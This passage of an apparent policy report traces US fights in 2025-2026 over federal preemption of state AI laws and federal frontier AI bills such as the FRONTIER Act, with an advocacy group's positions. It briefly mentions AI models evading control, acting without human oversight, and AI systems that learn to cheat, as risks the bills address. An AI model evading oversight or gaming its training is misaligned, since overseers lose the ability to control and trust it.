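Supporters of preemption also argued that state laws slow innovation. ARI responded on June 20 with a short paper, *State-Level AI Laws May Drive Adoption of AI Tools* (Nonnecke, 2025). Nonnecke used a tracker from the law firm Orrick to count the AI laws in effect in each state and compared the counts with Google Trends data on searches for three chatbots. Google Trends measures a topic's share of all searches in a state, so large states do not score higher just for having more people.

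States with more AI laws tended to have more searches for AI chatbots. The correlation was 0.42 for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Gemini and 0.45 for Claude, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in the number of laws account for roughly a fifth of the variation in search interest. With fifty states, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation this large. The three results are not independent, though, because each uses the same law counts and people who search for one chatbot often search for the others.

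Nonnecke concludes that state AI laws do not hinder interest in these tools and "may help drive it". The data cannot establish either claim. California has a large technology industry, which would lead to more searches for chatbots and more AI bills whether or not the bills affected the searches. Nonnecke names active tech sectors and better digital infrastructure as possible explanations. Interest in the tools could also lead to the bills, if legislators are responding to what their constituents already use.

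Searches are an imperfect measure of adoption as well. A daily user may open an app without searching for it, and someone who has just read about a chatbot lawsuit may search for the name without ever trying the product. The law count is also imperfect, because a disclosure rule counts as much as a broad liability law. A better test would compare the change in chatbot use after a state's law took effect with the change in similar states that passed no law. Even that would not answer Frazier and Thierer, whose main concern is the cost to companies that build AI, because a Colorado resident can use a chatbot every day while a local startup struggles with the state's rules.

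### The defense bill

In July, the administration's AI Action Plan endorsed a more limited form of preemption, and by September members of Congress were drafting new proposals, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). On November 17, reports emerged that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which was attractive because Congress treats it as a bill that must pass. Trump backed the idea on social media the next day, according to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025).

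The House and Senate had each passed a version of the NDAA without preemption, so Majority Leader Steve Scalise was trying to add it during the final negotiations. No one had published the text of the proposal, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, called this "the worst kind of backroom politics" and predicted that the measure would block laws on children's safety and deepfakes. That prediction was a guess based on the earlier moratorium, since nobody outside the negotiations could check what the new proposal covered.

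State lawmakers sent Congress another letter, which MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* says had more than 290 signers, although its party figures add up to 280. Of those, 103 were Republicans, a smaller share than in June. On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that leaders were considering other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). In MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Carson credited a coalition of parents, workers, faith leaders and state lawmakers.

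### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". He told agencies to look for ways to challenge or discourage state laws under the powers they already had, because the order could not preempt state law by itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that preemption requires a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized, and that companies must keep following a state's AI law until a court blocks it.

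Most of them were slow to act. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom reviewed their progress as of June 22, 2026. Only the Justice Department had met the March 11 deadline.

| Instruction | Responsible body | Status on June 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Justice Department | Created January 9 |
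| Publish an evaluation of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | Overdue |
| Explain which states could lose some BEAD money over their AI laws | Commerce Department | Overdue |
| Consider a national disclosure standard that would override state rules | Federal Communications Commission | Waiting for the Commerce evaluation |
| Explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission | Overdue |
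| Draft a bill to preempt state AI laws | White House advisers | Framework for Congress released in March |

The task force had its first success in Colorado. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act, one of the six laws that Haykel had considered most at risk from the moratorium. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement three days after that. State lawmakers then advanced a bill to replace the act with a narrower one. Because Colorado gave way so quickly, the case is weak evidence of how the administration's arguments would fare against a state that defended its law.

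One of those arguments relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly restrict interstate commerce even where Congress has passed no law. Ropes & Gray notes that the Supreme Court recently held that a state law's effects outside the state are not enough to invalidate it. Laws that favor local companies are easier to challenge, but most state AI laws treat local and outside developers alike. The complaint that California sets rules for the whole country is therefore a stronger argument in Congress than in court.

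Lawsuits are also slow, since each one targets a single law. Jung concluded that only Congress could preempt state AI laws broadly. By then, the White House had shifted its attention to Congress. Its March 2026 framework asked lawmakers to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" on AI.

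## Late 2025 to December 2026: Federal bills on frontier AI

While the White House pressed Congress to override state AI laws, a few members of Congress were writing rules for the companies that build the most capable models. ARI has supported such rules, including mandatory testing and outside audits, but has so far refused to give up state laws in exchange. This account of ARI's positions relies on its press releases and a letter from Carson because Bullock has no known signed work on any of the bills.

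### Testing before release

In late 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a Department of Energy testing program and meet the department's requirements before release. The tests would examine whether people could use a system as a weapon and whether its developer could lose control of it.

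Carson called the bill "a welcome show of bipartisan support" for rules that protect the public, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. He argued that if AI companies are right that their systems could surpass human intelligence, Congress has to take oversight seriously. ARI's statement mentions no limit on state law, so the bill was easy for ARI to support. The statement is also vague about whether developers' models must pass the department's tests or developers must only submit them for testing, which is a much weaker requirement.

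Carson asked for something closer to government approval in May 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic had given a restricted group access to Claude Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House was considering reviewing such models before release. In ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), Carson urged President Trump to award federal contracts only to developers that had completed an evaluation and received "a greenlight for release". A developer with no government customers could have ignored that condition, so the letter also called for a law and for a Commerce Department office that could impose civil penalties.

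Carson's proposal would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million on computing power for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. He also saw that officials might abuse a review, and the letter recommended that reviewers recuse themselves if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the model's developer. Trump's executive order, signed around the start of June, made the reviews voluntary.

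### The Great American AI Act

Days later, on June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes the draft's main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private assessor, to check twice a year whether those measures were adequate.

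In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. It exempted general laws, as well as rules about what happens after deployment.

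People disagreed about what this covered. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's training data law, AB 2013, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft did not distinguish between preempting and "federalizing". Yet the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's law would survive.

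Charlie Bullock, the lawyer at LawAI, expected courts to read the clause broadly. He pointed to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because, in practice, the ban regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not allow states to do. By the same reasoning, a state safety rule for chatbots could count as a rule about development if companies could comply only by retraining the model.

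Carson called the preemption clause a "generational mistake" and argued that states had acted as a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Earlier that week, ARI had started an ad campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. It also supported a petition there that had more than 3,800 signatures at its launch, according to Encode, an AI advocacy group. Trahan was a sensible target because Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption.

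Over 200 state lawmakers from 42 states then wrote to Congress to oppose the clause. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the letter, which MacKenzie quotes in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. The lawmakers complained that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This was wrong about catastrophic risk, for which the draft contained a detailed framework. The complaint is fairer for the letter's other subjects, such as copyrighted training data and discrimination against workers and homebuyers, because the draft's duties for developers mostly concerned catastrophic risk.

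### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill based on the draft's frontier provisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, or has started to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
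| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire an IVO, which reports at least every six months |

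The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, takes seriously harmful actions without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model and the loss of control over one.

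The annual audit checks whether a company did what it promised. A company that promised to test whether its models help with biological weapons could therefore pass the audit by running a weak test. The IVO is supposed to assess whether the test is good enough.

The bill's spending thresholds exclude some companies that Carson's May letter would have covered. A lab that spent $250 million a year on frontier training and little else would easily exceed Carson's threshold. But its three-year total of $750 million would fall short of the bill's large tier, so it would not need a framework or an audit. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem if developers learn to build dangerous models with less money and computing power.

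### Who decides whether to release a risky model?

Suppose a very large developer builds a model that speeds up drug research. In testing, the model also produces useful, unpublished advice on making a virus more contagious. The developer adds filters that block most requests for such advice, but not all.

The company sets out in its framework how much risk it will accept, within minimum requirements that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets. The company assesses the model and decides whether to release it, without needing anyone's approval. It must publish the results of its risk assessments, with some redactions, but can wait until the day of release to do so.

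The IVO has access to the company's staff and records, so it may object before the release. Its standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the company expects the research to save 50 lives and sees a one-in-1,000 chance of an outbreak that kills 10,000 people, the expected loss is 10 lives and the release looks acceptable. If the IVO thinks the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is 100 lives and the release looks unacceptable. There may be little evidence to settle the disagreement, and the company makes money only if it releases the model.

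The IVO can recommend stronger filters, and the company then has 14 days to explain in writing what it has done or plans to do. It faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it doesn't respond, but the bill lists no fine for following the advice poorly or not at all. The bill does require the Commerce Department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", although it's unclear whether these would apply to developers or only to IVOs.

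If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that stops the model at once and lasts up to 45 days. The company can request a hearing, where the government has to justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison.

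The Secretary could also act before release, because the power covers development and internal use. "Imminent" is a lower bar than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster does not have to be close. The company's decision would still stand unless the Secretary learned of the danger and decided to step in.

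In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that the bill leaves the release of dangerous models to companies with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems". He credited the sponsors for including the power to halt deployment and asked for a serious debate about who should make the first decision on release. The objection is strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone can copy published weights, so a later order could not undo the release. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the Secretary can still cut off access, though perhaps after some harm has occurred.

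Government reviewers could delay useful models, and an administration could use the approval process to punish a company it disliked, which Carson's recusal proposal was meant to prevent. On June 12, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Charlie Bullock objected that Anthropic had received no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency procedure.

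### What states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws that impose such obligations. The bill exempts laws that protect minors, general laws, most rules for businesses that use AI, and states' own purchases of AI.

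All three laws require developers to publish safety frameworks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and only Illinois requires outside audits. The FRONTIER Act includes all these requirements, so states would mainly lose the power to require more. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and sue companies under the federal law, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would pause the state's.

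Carson objected that preemption would begin immediately while the federal system "will take years to set up". The dates in the bill largely support this. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules for IVOs, and once the first suitable IVO was licensed, very large developers would have another year to hire one. If everyone used the full time, the first assessments would start more than eighteen months after the bill became law. The reporting requirement for new models would apply from the start, so the gap would be partial. Congress could close it by leaving each state rule in force until the matching federal duty begins.

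Carson also warned that the clause might reach laws that protect patients and consumers. He has a good argument, because the section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a "material failure of a safety mitigation", and does not limit these to catastrophes. It could therefore block a state law that required developers to report when a medical model's safeguards failed and a patient was hurt.

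ARI said the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue to report violations, which is a slight overstatement, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who discovered a false safety report would have no such channel, and the bill offers no protection from retaliation. In September, ARI urged the Senate to pass a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

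Critics of preemption gained a much narrower clause than the one in the June draft but lost the three-year limit. Carson complained that the bill would permanently tie states' hands "on AI laws", which overstates its scope. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. ARI probably had some influence, but many other groups had also objected to the draft.

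### The case for a single standard

Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", and Peters contrasted the FRONTIER Act with a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The patchwork argument is weaker here than for AI laws in general, because the three state laws are so similar that a company can probably reuse most of its California framework in New York. The similarity also means states would give up less if Congress enacted the same duties nationally.

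Charlie Bullock made a better argument for federal rules, which is that the federal government has more capacity to enforce them. In Illinois, companies pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, and the state law gives no agency explicit authority to write detailed rules. A federal agency could license auditors and set standards for their independence. It could also set minimum standards for frameworks, whereas xAI could comply with California's law by publishing what he called a "barebones" one. He thought it would be reasonable to replace the state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones, and the FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that than the June draft did.

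Critics doubt that the government would use this capacity. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said of the June draft that without federal staff to enforce it, "it's just words on paper". Charlie Bullock noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Charlie Bullock also worried that Congress might lock in rules written for 2026 models, since states have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws. That concern is greater for the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause never expires.

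NetChoice, a technology trade group, broadly supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and was concerned about companies' trade secrets. Anthropic later drafted its own federal bill. ARI lists an October 19 statement raising concerns about that bill's safety standards, assurance and preemption.

### Voluntary commitments

ARI welcomes voluntary commitments but does not think they justify displacing state law. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, which proposed voluntary standards and testing tools. In MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*, Carson called the bill "thoughtful" but said the next step should be "mandatory testing and evaluation, not preemption".

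ARI similarly applauded the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on September 12, 2026, when they committed to independent evaluators for powerful models. It urged the federal government to turn the commitments into enforceable safeguards. Four days later, a coalition of more than two dozen organizations and AI safety leaders told Congress not to pass any AI framework without clear safety standards, and ARI publicized the demand.

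On September 29, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its safety commitments are voluntary. ARI's list of statements through October 19 does not include one on the accord. Judging by its earlier responses, ARI would probably want Congress to make the commitments binding.

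### The bills' prospects and ARI's work in the states

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September 9. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and to add language on containing AI systems. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. As of early December, the FRONTIER Act has had no known floor vote. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

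Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted that they would focus on investigations and considered comprehensive AI legislation unlikely. He expected states to keep passing laws on topics like chatbots and deepfakes.

ARI is preparing for that possibility with its new state program. Rocco quotes Carson as arguing that ARI can no longer treat the states as "a secondary front", because industry is already investing heavily there. ARI began hiring for two of the dozen planned positions in September. The program covers risks to workers and children as well as frontier AI, so ARI would still have state work to do if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, though it could no longer seek stronger state rules on audits or incident reports for frontier developers.

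### Who wrote ARI's work on frontier models?

Haykel, now associate director of policy, is the known author of most of this research. ARI's page *Iskandar Haykel* lists "After Mythos", an April 2026 post that Carson cited in the letter to Trump. It also lists "The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance", on the minimum conditions for a federal framework, and "Responsible Innovation at the Frontier", ARI's blueprint for federal oversight. Bullock may have contributed to these as a colleague or co-author, but there is no known evidence that he did.

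Three posts from 2025 have no known author, and Bullock could have written any of them. The posts cover the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and AI systems that learn to cheat. ARI's index of Policy Bytes summarizes them without bylines, and Haykel's page does not include them.
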